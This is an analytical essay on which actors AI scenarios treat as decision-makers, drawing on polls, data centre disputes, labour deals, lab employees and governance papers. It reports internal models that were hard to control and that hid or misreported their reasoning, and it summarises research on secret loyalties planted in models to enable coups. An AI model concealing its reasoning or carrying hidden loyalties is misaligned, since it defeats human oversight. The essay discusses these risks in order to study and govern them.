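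Other projects have gone ahead despite local objections. In New Mexico, farmers and ranchers worried that Project Jupiter, a $165 billion complex for Oracle and OpenAI, would use scarce water, and an environmental group challenged the state's approval of the project's wells. Levy (2026) reported in *Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm elections* that the companies were still building it in August. Five large technology companies expected to spend more than $700 billion on American data centres in 2026.

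A town can usually block only its own site, and a company with that much money can look for another. Host countries have the same weakness when they compete for data centres. But it matters less as more places refuse. Ohio already had 125 local moratoriums before the November votes (Rogelberg 2026, *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*). Enough refusals could slow AI development by making computing power scarcer or more expensive, but nobody has shown that this has happened yet.

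If opposition to data centres did slow AI development, the slowdown would be partly a side effect of other concerns. In a survey about what worried voters about data centres, 23% chose higher electricity bills and 15% chose harms from AI. Cheaper electricity might therefore satisfy many of the people now blocking these projects, but it wouldn't address fears of superintelligence.

### Whether AI changed the midterm results

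Measuring the effect on the congressional elections is harder, because the answer depends so much on the question. Lundry compares several surveys:

| Survey | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll | How big a factor were AI and data centres in your vote for Congress? | 56% said crucial or major |
| AP Voter Poll | How important were AI data centres? | About 25% said crucial |
| TrueDot, whole sample | What was the most important issue in your vote? | 3% said data centres |
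| TrueDot, first half | How much did candidates' positions on data centres influence you? | 57% said a lot or some |
| TrueDot, second half | Did their positions influence you at all? If so, how much? | 33% said they had an influence |

TrueDot interviewed 1,952 registered voters on 29 October and divided them at random into two halves. OpenAI paid for the survey, which is a reason to be careful with the headline figure of 3%. But the funding can't easily explain the gap between the two halves, since both answered the same pollster in the same week. Most likely, many people will say an issue mattered somewhat unless the pollster first offers them a chance to say it didn't.

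An issue can influence people without changing whom they vote for. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republicans opposed a data centre in their area but still voted predominantly for Republican candidates. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) classified 13 of the 15 defeated House Republicans as AI boosters, using its own scorecard. This is weak evidence that they lost because of their position on AI, since Republicans in Congress tended to favour data centres and the party lost heavily for other reasons too.

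Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) notes that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. It suggests this was because Republicans had also turned against data centres, so the issue no longer distinguished the candidates. If so, voters had influenced candidates' positions before the election. In Wisconsin, the Democrat David Crowley opposed a moratorium until his Republican opponent attacked him for being too soft. Crowley then supported one, and won the governorship. According to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026), 32 of the 34 winners in the governor's races that had been called supported stronger regulation or restrictions, and twelve supported a ban or moratorium.

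Counting only the people who switched their votes would miss this kind of influence. It is also fairly weak until the winners act. Two days after the election, Crowley was still discussing what to propose, and the ideas he mentioned concerned water, energy costs and local consent. On the same day, OpenAI published new commitments to the communities around its data centres. Neither his ideas nor those commitments would limit what the company trains there.

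The AI industry's political spending had mixed results. Super PACs can spend unlimited money on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. But Alex Bores, who wrote an AI safety bill in New York's legislature, lost his congressional primary in June. The two main AI networks had spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing him, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of an investigation by the Intercept. Because the money funded both sides, the race didn't simply pit the industry against the public, and we can't tell how many votes the spending changed.

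### What state laws changed

State legislators have given the public's worries more legal force than Congress has. In September 2025, California's governor signed SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents to the state. He had vetoed a more demanding bill the year before. Bores's bill, the RAISE Act, became law in New York in December 2025, but only after the governor negotiated changes, including a cut in the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

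Both laws changed what companies have to disclose, but neither lets residents stop a dangerous model. They also show that a popular bill can lose much of its force before it passes. Companies had a say in the final text that poll respondents did not have.

States also defended their power to pass such laws. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Governors and attorneys general from both parties had campaigned against the moratorium, along with child safety groups and musicians. The senators probably took some of this opposition into account, though it is hard to say which group mattered most. The dispute continued in December, when President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

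### What workers have won

Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that he could imagine self-driving trucks running on the motorway around the clock. A driver with that worry can vote like anyone else. Workers can also stop working, which gives them a power that other voters lack because their employer loses money.

Video game performers in the American union SAG-AFTRA went on strike for nearly eleven months. The contract they ratified in July 2025 requires companies to get a performer's consent before making a digital replica, and to disclose how they use it. Performers can also suspend their consent during a strike. Without this term, a company with good replicas of its actors could keep producing new dialogue while they were on the picket line. The contract doesn't stop a company from using a synthetic voice that isn't based on anyone in particular.

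Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts struck for three days in October 2024. The six-year contract they ratified the following February raised wages by about 62% and kept a ban on fully automated terminals. Port automation differs from language models, but the case shows what workers can get when their employers can't quickly replace them or move the work away from the coast.

Carmakers can move work to factories where a union has no say. In January 2026, the union at Hyundai in South Korea declared that no humanoid robot would enter its plants without an agreement between labour and management. Hyundai had announced that it would first use the robots at its factory in the US state of Georgia, where the Korean union doesn't represent the workers.

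Workers have had less success with legislation. California's unions sponsored SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act". It would have required employers to tell workers about automated decision systems and barred them from relying on such a system alone to discipline or fire someone. The bill passed the legislature, but the governor vetoed it in October 2025, saying its notice requirements were too broad. In the AP-NORC poll a year later, about eight in ten Americans wanted the government to make protecting workers a priority, though they might not agree on any particular bill.

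These workers were decision-makers about how AI was used in their own jobs, but none of the agreements affects how quickly a frontier lab builds its next model. "Affected party" is therefore a reasonable label for workers in a scenario about who gets to superintelligence first. It fits poorly in a scenario about what happens to employment, because workers could still bargain over the result.

### What lab employees can refuse

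Employees of frontier labs are much fewer, but they are closer to the decisions. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, argues that they should count as geopolitical actors, meaning people who affect the balance of power between states. The argument has roughly four steps:

1. Governments benefit from having powerful technology companies, so they are reluctant to restrain them.
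2. AI companies have therefore begun to make decisions that normally belong to states.
3. The companies depend on researchers and engineers whose skills are scarce and who can easily find other jobs.
4. If these employees act together, they can change what the companies build and whom they build it for.

Reis limits the argument to researchers and engineers, leaving out the lower-paid people who label data or moderate content. The third step of the argument explains why, because a company can replace a data labeller much more easily than a researcher or engineer.

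The best-known precedent is the 2018 protest by thousands of Google employees against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google then let its contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons. The employees clearly changed what Google did, but the Pentagon continued the programme with other companies, and Google dropped the promise in February 2025. Reis acknowledges that companies have recently done more military work with less resistance from their staff.

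The argument is weakest between its second step and its fourth. A company can greatly influence world events while nearly all its employees carry out instructions. Scarce skills give employees a chance to refuse, but refusing works only if enough of them do it at once and no rival company will do the work instead.

In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Hundreds of employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, asking their own companies to take the same position. OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon anyway, then amended it within days to add limits on domestic surveillance. Employees, customers and journalists had all criticized the agreement, so it is unclear how much the employees influenced the amendment.

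In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees filed a court brief opposing the company's plan to remove its business from the control of its nonprofit parent. The next month, OpenAI said that the nonprofit would stay in control. It attributed the decision to talks with civic leaders and with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had the legal power to block the plan. The former employees could offer only their knowledge of the company, though the attorneys general may have found it useful.

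Individual resignations have usually achieved less. The researcher Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI in February 2026 over its decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT and published her reasons in the *New York Times*, but OpenAI kept running the advertisements. A resignation can inform the public, though it also removes a critic from the company.

In November 2026, a much larger disagreement became public. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. The sources said the models were difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests, and that some hid their reasoning or gave false accounts of it. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others think the companies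 should stop training new models. Several employees feared that executives would put profits before safety.

The report isn't a survey, so we don't know what share of the staff agrees. It also doesn't describe a decision that employees forced. OpenAI told Axios it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. Staff concerns may have contributed to either decision, but executives at both companies had also been warning publicly about the speed of development.

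One option under discussion is to keep the most powerful models inside the companies. This would protect the public from some kinds of misuse, but as Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". It would also change who could object. Customers would have no product to refuse, and voters can't easily demand rules for a model they have never heard of. Employees would be almost the only people outside management who knew what the models could do.

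California's SB 53 bars companies from punishing some workers who report a serious danger to the authorities, and it requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. However, the main protections cover staff who assess or manage safety risks, so an engineer who came across a problem by accident might not qualify.

### How people could lose their leverage

Most of these groups succeeded when somebody needed their labour, land or votes. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, makes the strongest case that this need could disappear. The argument runs as follows:

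1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. They also do so because they can't function without people. A government needs workers to tax, officials and soldiers to obey it, and enough public consent to keep order.
2. AI will be able to do more and more of this work, and do it more cheaply.
3. Companies and governments that hold back will lose to competitors that don't, so most will adopt it.
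4. As institutions come to need people less, they have less reason to serve them. Deliberate steering gets weaker too, because strikes, purchases and protests matter less to an institution that can do without the people involved.
5. The losses reinforce each other. A company that no longer needs workers can spend its profits on changing the law, and AI-made media can change what voters want.
6. People could end up permanently without influence, even if no AI system ever plots against them and nobody chooses the result.

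The third premise explains why people might take part in their own displacement. A manager who replaces a team, or an official who accepts an AI system's recommendation, may be choosing sensibly given what everyone else is doing. The Hyundai case is a small example, since a union that keeps robots out of one factory may only help another factory get ahead.

The fourth premise is the most open to dispute. Political scientists have long argued that governments with large oil revenues can neglect their citizens because they don't depend on taxing them. If so, AI could have a similar effect on many more countries. But *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, 2011) followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for resource wealth to make them less democratic. Norway was already a democracy when it became rich from oil, and it still is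 one. Institutions that people build while they have leverage may keep working after they lose some of it.

Pensioners also show that people can keep their rights and income after they stop working. This is only partly reassuring, because most adults in their countries still work, and soldiers and civil servants there expect to become pensioners too. A country where hardly anyone had paid work would be a harder test, and Norway doesn't provide it because most adults there have jobs.

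Another reply is that AI could strengthen people's influence. Someone with a trustworthy AI assistant might understand a planning application or a draft law well enough to oppose it, and might find others who agree. This resembles Buterin's argument about defence and has the same difficulty, because the assistants would have to be loyal to their users. The reply is strongest for the near future, when institutions still need people and new rules would still be enforceable.

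### How AI could make a coup easier

Gradual disempowerment could happen without anyone deliberately seizing power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, considers what could happen if someone tried to. Nobody has ever seized a country alone, because a plotter needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to keep the government running and a population that doesn't resist too much, and any of these groups can refuse.

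In December 2024, for example, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Some officers and soldiers held back from removing the legislators, who voted within hours to end martial law. Citizens and parliamentary staff also helped defeat the attempt by getting in the troops' way, but a force that obeyed every order might have prevented the vote.

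Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways AI could remove this check, all of which reduce the number of people who would have to agree. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to one person. Someone at a lab could build a secret loyalty into a model, and the armed forces might then adopt the model without noticing. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that is exceptionally good at planning, persuasion or hacking, and use it to do the work of thousands of helpers.

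Replacing soldiers with AI takes longer than replacing office workers, because somebody has to build the robots and put them under AI control. During that time, legislators could require military AI to obey the law rather than an individual, and buy it from several suppliers so that a secret loyalty in one supplier's systems wouldn't give anyone control of the whole force. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend safeguards of this kind, along with audits for hidden loyalties. Lab employees are best placed to notice such a loyalty, so they are a check on a coup as well as on an unsafe release. That check would disappear if AI systems did most of the research and only a handful of people supervised them.

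### Whether these arguments deny people agency

Kulveit's and Davidson's groups both base their arguments on people having real power today. If soldiers couldn't stop a coup, replacing them with machines wouldn't make one easier, and if governments didn't need workers, automation wouldn't take away any political influence. Both groups conclude that people could become passive in the future, not that they are passive by nature, and they give reasons that a reader can check.

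Automation can't explain why the public has no effect in a scenario set before automation has happened. *AI 2027* sets its unsuccessful Washington protest in late 2026, when companies still need planning permission, human staff and paying customers. It may be right that protesters wouldn't slow the leading lab, and the record so far gives that some support. But a scenario set that early needs some other reason, such as divided opposition, secrecy inside the labs, or a president willing to ignore the polls.

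## Whether the choice of actors shapes the recommendations

If a scenario understates protesters' power, its forecast will be slightly wrong. Bad advice is a more serious risk, because a writer who thinks only a president and a few chief executives matter may never consider what a dockworkers' union or the Dutch parliament could do.

The claim is that when a text treats only a few actors as decision-makers, that choice leads it to recommend measures only those actors can carry out and to overlook measures open to others. Anyone with a list of texts can check whether this pattern exists, but it is much harder to show that the choice of actors causes it. The ideal test would compare two texts by the same writer, based on the same beliefs about the technology and its dangers, one with more actors making choices than the other, but hardly anyone writes such a pair.

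Three other explanations would produce the same pattern:

- **The advice came first.** A writer who already wants a treaty puts the governments that would sign it at the centre of the story.
- **The cast and the advice have a common source.** The people who write, fund and read these texts are used to thinking about certain actors and certain measures.
- **The cast reflects who holds the computing power.** A few companies and two governments control most of it, so any accurate writer would show them deciding and address the advice to them.

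More than one of these explanations may be true, but they predict different things. If writers settle on their advice before choosing actors, those who change their aims should also change which actors they include. If the advice and the choice of actors have a common source, writers from the same circle should resemble each other more than writers who only share a fear. If computing power explains the choice of actors, writers of all camps should include roughly the same actors, among them the countries that make the chips.

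### Comparing texts in pairs

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* and MIRI's draft agreement both rely mainly on the American and Chinese governments but recommend nearly opposite things. Aschenbrenner wants the American government to build superintelligence before China does, while MIRI wants both governments to stop anyone from building it. *Superintelligence Strategy* uses the same two governments and has them threaten each other's projects. The choice of actors therefore can't determine whether a writer recommends racing, stopping or threatening. The writer's view of the danger seems to matter more. It also mattered in RAND's exercises, where players advising the same president disagreed depending on whether they worried more about China or about AI.

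Still, nearly all the main measures in these three texts need a powerful state, whether to spend trillions of dollars, attack a data centre or send inspectors abroad. The choice of actors may limit which measures a writer considers without determining which one the writer recommends. This claim is weaker than the original but fits these texts better. The other explanations remain possible, since all these writers were looking at the same distribution of chips and may have wanted state action from the start.

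MIRI's agreement and *A Narrow Path* are both motivated by a fear of superintelligence, but they rely on different actors. MIRI's agreement starts with a coalition led by the United States and China, whereas *A Narrow Path* starts with national bans and licences that any legislature could pass. The goal seems to follow from the shared fear, and the first step from the choice of actors. However, ControlAI, which published *A Narrow Path*, campaigns among legislators, so it had a reason to look for measures that they could pass on their own.

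The difference is larger between Plan A and the World Internet Conference's framework, though both would let governments jointly halt dangerous development. Plan A relies on two governments and their control of chips, and its measures include tracing chips and building data centres that the other side can easily destroy. The framework relies on the United Nations, and its measures include published assessments, development funds and perhaps a way for citizens to bring disputes. The original claim predicts this difference. Computing power can't explain it, because the same countries and companies held that power when both texts appeared. But who wrote each text can explain both its choice of actors and its measures, since a small American team wrote Plan A and Chinese research institutions led the writing of the framework.

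*AI 2027* and Plan A come from the same organisation and share some writers. The public is at most a constraint in *AI 2027*, but in Plan A voters adopt a citizens' dividend and outsiders can study how companies train their models. The purpose changed from predicting to recommending. Scott Alexander's explanation that the writers had America make only good choices is the clearest evidence in the nine texts that writers can decide on their advice before they choose the actors.

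The number of actors also seems to have changed the advice in one case. Kokotajlo later became interested in having the United States regulate its own companies first. This required a different view of how many governments had to act, but not a new view of AI's dangers.

The last pair of texts features different actors but gives some of the same advice. The Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the same month that *AI 2027* came out. The essay compares AI to electricity and the internet and rejects treating it as something like a separate species. The organisations that adopt AI therefore matter a great deal in the essay, while they hardly matter at all in *AI 2027*. Yet *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor 2025), which Kapoor wrote with Kokotajlo and others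 from both teams, describes substantial agreement about near-term policy priorities. This counts against a strong version of the claim that the choice of actors shapes the recommendations. But the writers had set out to find agreement, so measures that only one team cared about had little chance of being included.

### The story of a race with China

Race framing, which describes AI development as a contest that one company or country will win, is probably the most common reason for giving the main roles to the United States and China. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge distinguished the dangers of a real race from the dangers of talking as if there were one. They warned that such talk could discourage careful discussion and might help start a race.

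Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in 2025, calling the idea of a US–China race for global dominance largely a fiction. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage making the same argument, which says that hardly anyone outside the West promotes the strong version of this idea and that the real race to AGI is mostly between US-based companies. He also helped lead the programme behind the World Internet Conference's framework, so he has both studied and taken part in the dispute over who counts as a decision-maker.

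The evidence about China partly supports him. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on research he co-wrote, reports that China's most comprehensive AI plan doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, and that the government has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, but they have far less money for it than their American rivals. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) also concludes that China doesn't yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. Computing power can explain why so many scenarios include China, but not why they so often show its leaders as committed to a race.

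American policy since 2022 is another case in which the same actors appear with opposed recommendations. The Biden and Trump administrations were both competing with China, but they disagreed about whether to sell it advanced chips. According to Transformer, Biden's officials used the race to justify withholding them. Under Trump, the White House AI adviser David Sacks defined winning as getting the world to run on American technology, and argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than on Chinese ones.

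Companies have cited the race with China to support an even wider range of requests. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that restricting facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. OpenAI's submission on Trump's AI Action Plan mentions China more than 30 times and brings it into every proposal, including one for looser copyright rules on training data. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the general view that states should keep rules to a minimum because outrunning the rival matters most. Since companies use the same argument for so many different requests, they probably decided what they wanted first and then cited the race to justify it.

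A company's submission exists to get something for the company, but it would be unfair to assume the same motive in every strategy writer. Aschenbrenner's case is harder to judge. Soon after publishing *Situational Awareness*, he started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and reportedly manages over $1.5 billion. This gives him a financial interest in the build-out he recommends, but someone who sincerely believed his forecast might have made the same investments.

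*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, suggests how the story reaches legislators. Industry witnesses linked American values to lightly regulated AI development, and several senators then took up the link. This order suggests that the witnesses influenced the senators, but procedure partly explains it, because witnesses read their statements before most senators speak, and some of the senators had probably already worried about China for years.

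Other papers make broader claims about such stories. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turbov, 2026) argues that the focus on two countries makes Western policymakers overlook the many other forums where governments already cooperate on AI. *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy* (Boine) goes furthest, calling the choice of narrative "a form of governance". *How national narratives drive AI policy* (Yang, Luengo Palomino and colleagues, 2026) attributes differences between American, Chinese and European rules partly to national stories. All three claims are plausible, but case studies can't easily separate the effect of a story from the effect of the interests that made it popular.

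The critics of the race story are also a fairly small circle. Turbov works on a Cambridge project, and Ó hÉigeartaigh is at Cambridge too. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports that the project's essays warn that the race framing could become self-fulfilling and narrow political choices. The critics' agreement should be discounted as much as agreement between scenario writers who read each other's drafts.

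A paper can focus mainly on the United States and China and still advise against a race between them, as Rendall and colleagues do. They cite three dangers: the rival might win, the competition might cause a war, or both countries might lose control of the AI. They recommend that the United States work on safety both alone and with others.

### How stories affect readers

An experiment in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 report by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, comes closest to testing the effect of race framing. All the participants, who were American adults, read that an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read one of three short articles:

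1. A security official said the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead.
2. Elon Musk warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
3. Stephen Hawking gave a similar warning and appealed to the good of all people.

Only the Musk article had a clear effect, lowering agreement with more investment in military AI by 27%. The Hawking article also warned of war, so it is odd that it had so little effect. The wording or the speaker may explain the difference, but it could also be partly luck, since the experiment tested three articles against two policy statements and only one of the six results was clear.

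A bigger problem with using the experiment to study the choice of actors is that all participants, including those who got no article, read about the same two countries. Only the message varied. A better test would describe the same danger to everyone, but for some readers add a regulator, a chip supplier or a union that has a real choice to make, and then ask all of them what should be done. No published experiment appears to have tried this with AI.

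Narrative Policy Framework researchers have varied the characters in stories on other subjects. In *Characters matter* (2019), Elizabeth Shanahan and colleagues had 90 people in flood-prone parts of Montana turn a dial to record their feelings while they listened to flood warnings. Stories with heroes and stories in which victims became heroes produced positive feelings, while stories with only victims produced slightly negative ones. This finding may apply to AI scenarios in which workers do nothing except lose their jobs, but people's feelings during a story are only weak evidence of which policies they would support.

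Stories tend to have modest effects. Kurt Braddock and James Price Dillard's meta-analysis (2016) found correlations of 0.17 between reading a story and holding beliefs that match it, and 0.19 for attitudes. Squaring these figures shows that the story accounts for about 3–4% of the differences between people. An effect of this size could matter in a close vote, but it wouldn't explain why a whole field prefers certain measures. However, a person who reads dozens of scenarios with the same cast may be affected more than someone who reads one.

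Some critics think that stories about superintelligence draw attention away from people whom AI is already harming. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that governments increasingly direct resources and rules towards hypothetical future systems, while labour protections and limits on surveillance depend on inadequate laws. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a similar worry in three experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but they still worried more about immediate harms. The public can apparently worry about both, but the experiments didn't cover officials with small staffs, who may find it harder.

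People can also accept that a rivalry exists without accepting the advice that usually comes with it. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% of 2,000 Americans rated the importance of US leadership in AI at least 6 out of 10. But Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in April 2026 most voters, when forced to choose, preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Across the seven countries in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the United States.

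### Who writes, who pays and who stays away

The best-known study of the field's shared habits, *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024) by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, examines web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. It argues that these activities support each other and hold together a community built on effective altruism (a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good), longtermism (which gives great moral weight to the far future) and research on human extinction. Members take jobs in technology companies, universities and policy organisations, and bring their ideas with them.

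If Ahmed and colleagues are right, a new writer may have learned to think about frontier labs and Washington long before starting a scenario. This would help explain why the scenarios feature such similar actors. It explains the advice less well, because writers with ties to this community recommend everything from a national project to a global halt. The study also didn't compare the actors in each text with the measures its writer recommends, so it can't show that one led to the other.

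Funding is also only loosely connected to the choice of actors. Transformer reports that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) funded RAND, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and a programme that placed AI fellows in Congress and federal agencies. It names RAND and CSET among the groups that seem to have shaped Biden's approach to China. But Transformer discloses that the same foundation is its own main funder, so the foundation has funded both the case for containing China and Transformer's attack on the race story. Funders can also add actors deliberately, as with the Astralis call for work on middle powers.

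Some of the missing actors have also chosen not to take part. Kagan-Kans (2026) argues in *The left is missing out on AI* that the political left has largely refused to engage seriously with advanced AI and prefers to mock or ignore it. The unions that negotiated over digital replicas and port automation are exceptions, but this refusal may still explain why so few scenarios come from people who would naturally put a union at the centre. *AI 2027* took a team of writers and many rounds of feedback, and a union that doubts the premise has little reason to spend money on an alternative.

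Some actors may also be left out before the writer considers whom to include. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, show that definitions of AGI contain political choices that look technical. OpenAI, for example, defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", which gives less weight to unpaid care. If a writer treats what to build as a technical question, engineers are the obvious people to answer it, and everyone else can only react to what the engineers build.

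### Officials who read and officials who act

Vice President Vance read *AI 2027*, which shows that a scenario can reach the top of a government but not that it changed anything there. In May 2025, Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* asked Vance whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. Similar reasoning prevails in the scenario's race ending, but the argument was common in Washington, so Vance may have heard it elsewhere. In July 2025, the administration published its AI Action Plan, which has "Winning the Race" in its title.

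In November 2024, five months after *Situational Awareness* appeared, a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. The timing doesn't show that *Situational Awareness* influenced the commission, because the comparison was available long before Aschenbrenner wrote. According to Transformer, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China already had an "AGI Manhattan Project", and one of the officials later decided that this was a sales pitch.

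There is better evidence of influence on the October 2022 export controls, which came before any of the nine texts. Transformer, citing *Wired*, traces the key work to a few people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office. The ideas reached government through people who took jobs there, without the help of a famous scenario. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* adds that an early concern about AI misuse in general became a concern about China in particular during 2021 and 2022. On this account, the set of actors narrowed before the government chose the measure, as the causal claim would predict. But officials may also have settled on China because they could use chip controls against a country but not against scattered criminals.

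In a discussion on the AI Futures Project blog, Kokotajlo said the team's top priority is being correct, followed by explaining its ideas to a wide audience, with powerful groups "maybe third". A reader in the same discussion argued that every scenario contains an unstated answer to who may decide and who can overrule them. If so, a wide audience could absorb a view of who matters that no one has argued for.

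### The case for a short list of decision-makers

A writer with only two actors may have left everyone else out on purpose, and there are good reasons for doing so.

The most obvious constraint is time. The EU's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law, and most of its rules applied later still. If superintelligence is two or three years away, an institution that doesn't exist yet will probably arrive too late, and so will a change in public opinion that has to wait for the next election. In that case, the people who matter will be those already in charge of governments and companies. Recommending a slow and inclusive process could then do harm if it gives everyone the impression that somebody is dealing with the problem.

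Secrecy leaves out even more people. If companies keep their strongest systems for internal use, the decisive choice might be made before voters or customers know about it.

Computing power is concentrated too. Brookings notes that modern AI research needs expensive resources that often only a small group of companies can afford, so a regulator has fewer places to watch. Two governments might be able to count the largest data centres, but no one could supervise millions of users. Ferguson (2026), a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers, and sees only financial and physical limits on them.

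The outcome could also depend on a single winner. In an article on AI and China, the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, explains "decisive strategic advantage", Bostrom's term for a technological lead large enough for complete world domination. If one lab or state could get such a lead within weeks, nobody else's choices would matter much afterwards. The article's writer doubts that this could happen, partly because China is not years behind the United States. But a writer who takes the possibility seriously has good reason to focus on the labs or states that might gain that lead first.

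Advice has to reach someone who can use it. A plan that calls for all of humanity to cooperate may give no particular person anything to do, while a plan for a president can specify which law to invoke and whom to call first. It would also be dishonest for a forecaster to predict a decisive public vote just to encourage readers, while believing it won't happen.

This is a strong case for concentrating on a few actors at the end of a fast race, but a weaker one for the particular actors these texts choose. If control of computing power were the test, Taiwan and the Netherlands would be decision-makers in *AI 2027* and Plan A, but these texts either omit them or treat them as affected parties or instruments. Secrecy is a reason to give more attention to lab employees, who can see what the public can't. Short timelines rule out new institutions but not existing ones. Residents of Wilmington,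 Ohio, for example, overturned a rezoning within nine months of the council's vote.

### The case for a longer list

Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, want people outside the companies and governments to make some of the decisions themselves. Their Democracy Levels framework measures how much power an organisation has given up. It has six levels, and the paper's example is a company that needs rules about how its AI may persuade people:

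- **L0:** The company writes the rules alone.
- **L1:** A representative group of citizens makes recommendations, and the company interprets them.
- **L2:** The group writes the rules, which take effect unless the company uses an agreed procedure to change or veto them.
- **L3:** The group's rules are binding.
- **L4:** The company commits in advance to a binding process whenever a certain condition is met.
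- **L5:** A democratic system also decides when and how to hold these processes.

Organisers would usually choose the group by lot, inform its members and give them time to discuss the question. Anthropic tried something similar when it asked a roughly representative group of Americans to propose and judge principles for an AI model. It trained a research model on the results and later used one of the principles for a model it released. The exercise is arguably L1, because Anthropic decided what to do with the answers.

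The levels are useful for checking promises of participation. The World Internet Conference's offer of feedback and discussion would be L1 at most. The Wilmington referendum was close to L4, since enough signatures forced a binding vote whether or not the council wanted one. Plan A's citizens can inspect a lot but have no direct vote on the pause.

Ovadya and colleagues also suggest that democratic processes might ease a race, because submitting to one shows that a company or country doesn't intend to seize power. This could help if rivals believed it. But a company bound by a citizens' decision might fall behind one that wasn't, and an organisation that promised L3 in a calm year might break the promise in a crisis. Ovadya and colleagues accept that an organisation must be able to bind itself legally or technically, and that a badly informed or unrepresentative group could bind it to a poor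 decision. The framework therefore works best for recurring questions, such as what a chatbot may say about elections, and worst for a vote like the one on Agent-4, which the committee had to take within days.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue for a longer list on different grounds. They expect AI to improve quickly and transform society, but they think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They chart opinion by how seriously people take AI's potential and how seriously they take the obstacles to its effects. In their view, many AI company leaders and, more surprisingly, some of the industry's strongest critics take only the potential seriously, which is why those critics concentrate on slowing the technology itself.

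If they are right, a belief about obstacles shapes both the choice of actors and the recommendations. Someone who thinks superintelligence will remove every obstacle has no reason to include a drug regulator. Someone who expects new medicines to still need years of clinical trials has to include the regulator, and may then recommend faster and better trials. This is another version of the common-source explanation, and it is a better explanation than funding or friendship because it accounts for why opponents can include the same actors.

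Kapoor and colleagues recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient, which they call the most neglected defence against AI's risks. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so keeping dangerous AI in a few hands can't be the only protection. Resilience includes work for people the nine texts hardly mention. Hospitals can prepare for outbreaks, water companies can repair their software, and employers can plan for changes in work. Buterin's suggestions about ventilation and rapid disease tests are similar.

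Their case depends on the obstacles lasting. They take seriously the possibility that AI could automate AI research, and they plan to measure progress towards it. In their early tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote. But if AI systems could soon do that research well, a hospital's new ventilation might come too late, or might protect the hospital from only one of many dangers. Resilience would also be useful in slower futures, and it doesn't require persuading China first.

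### Which measures each cast brings into view

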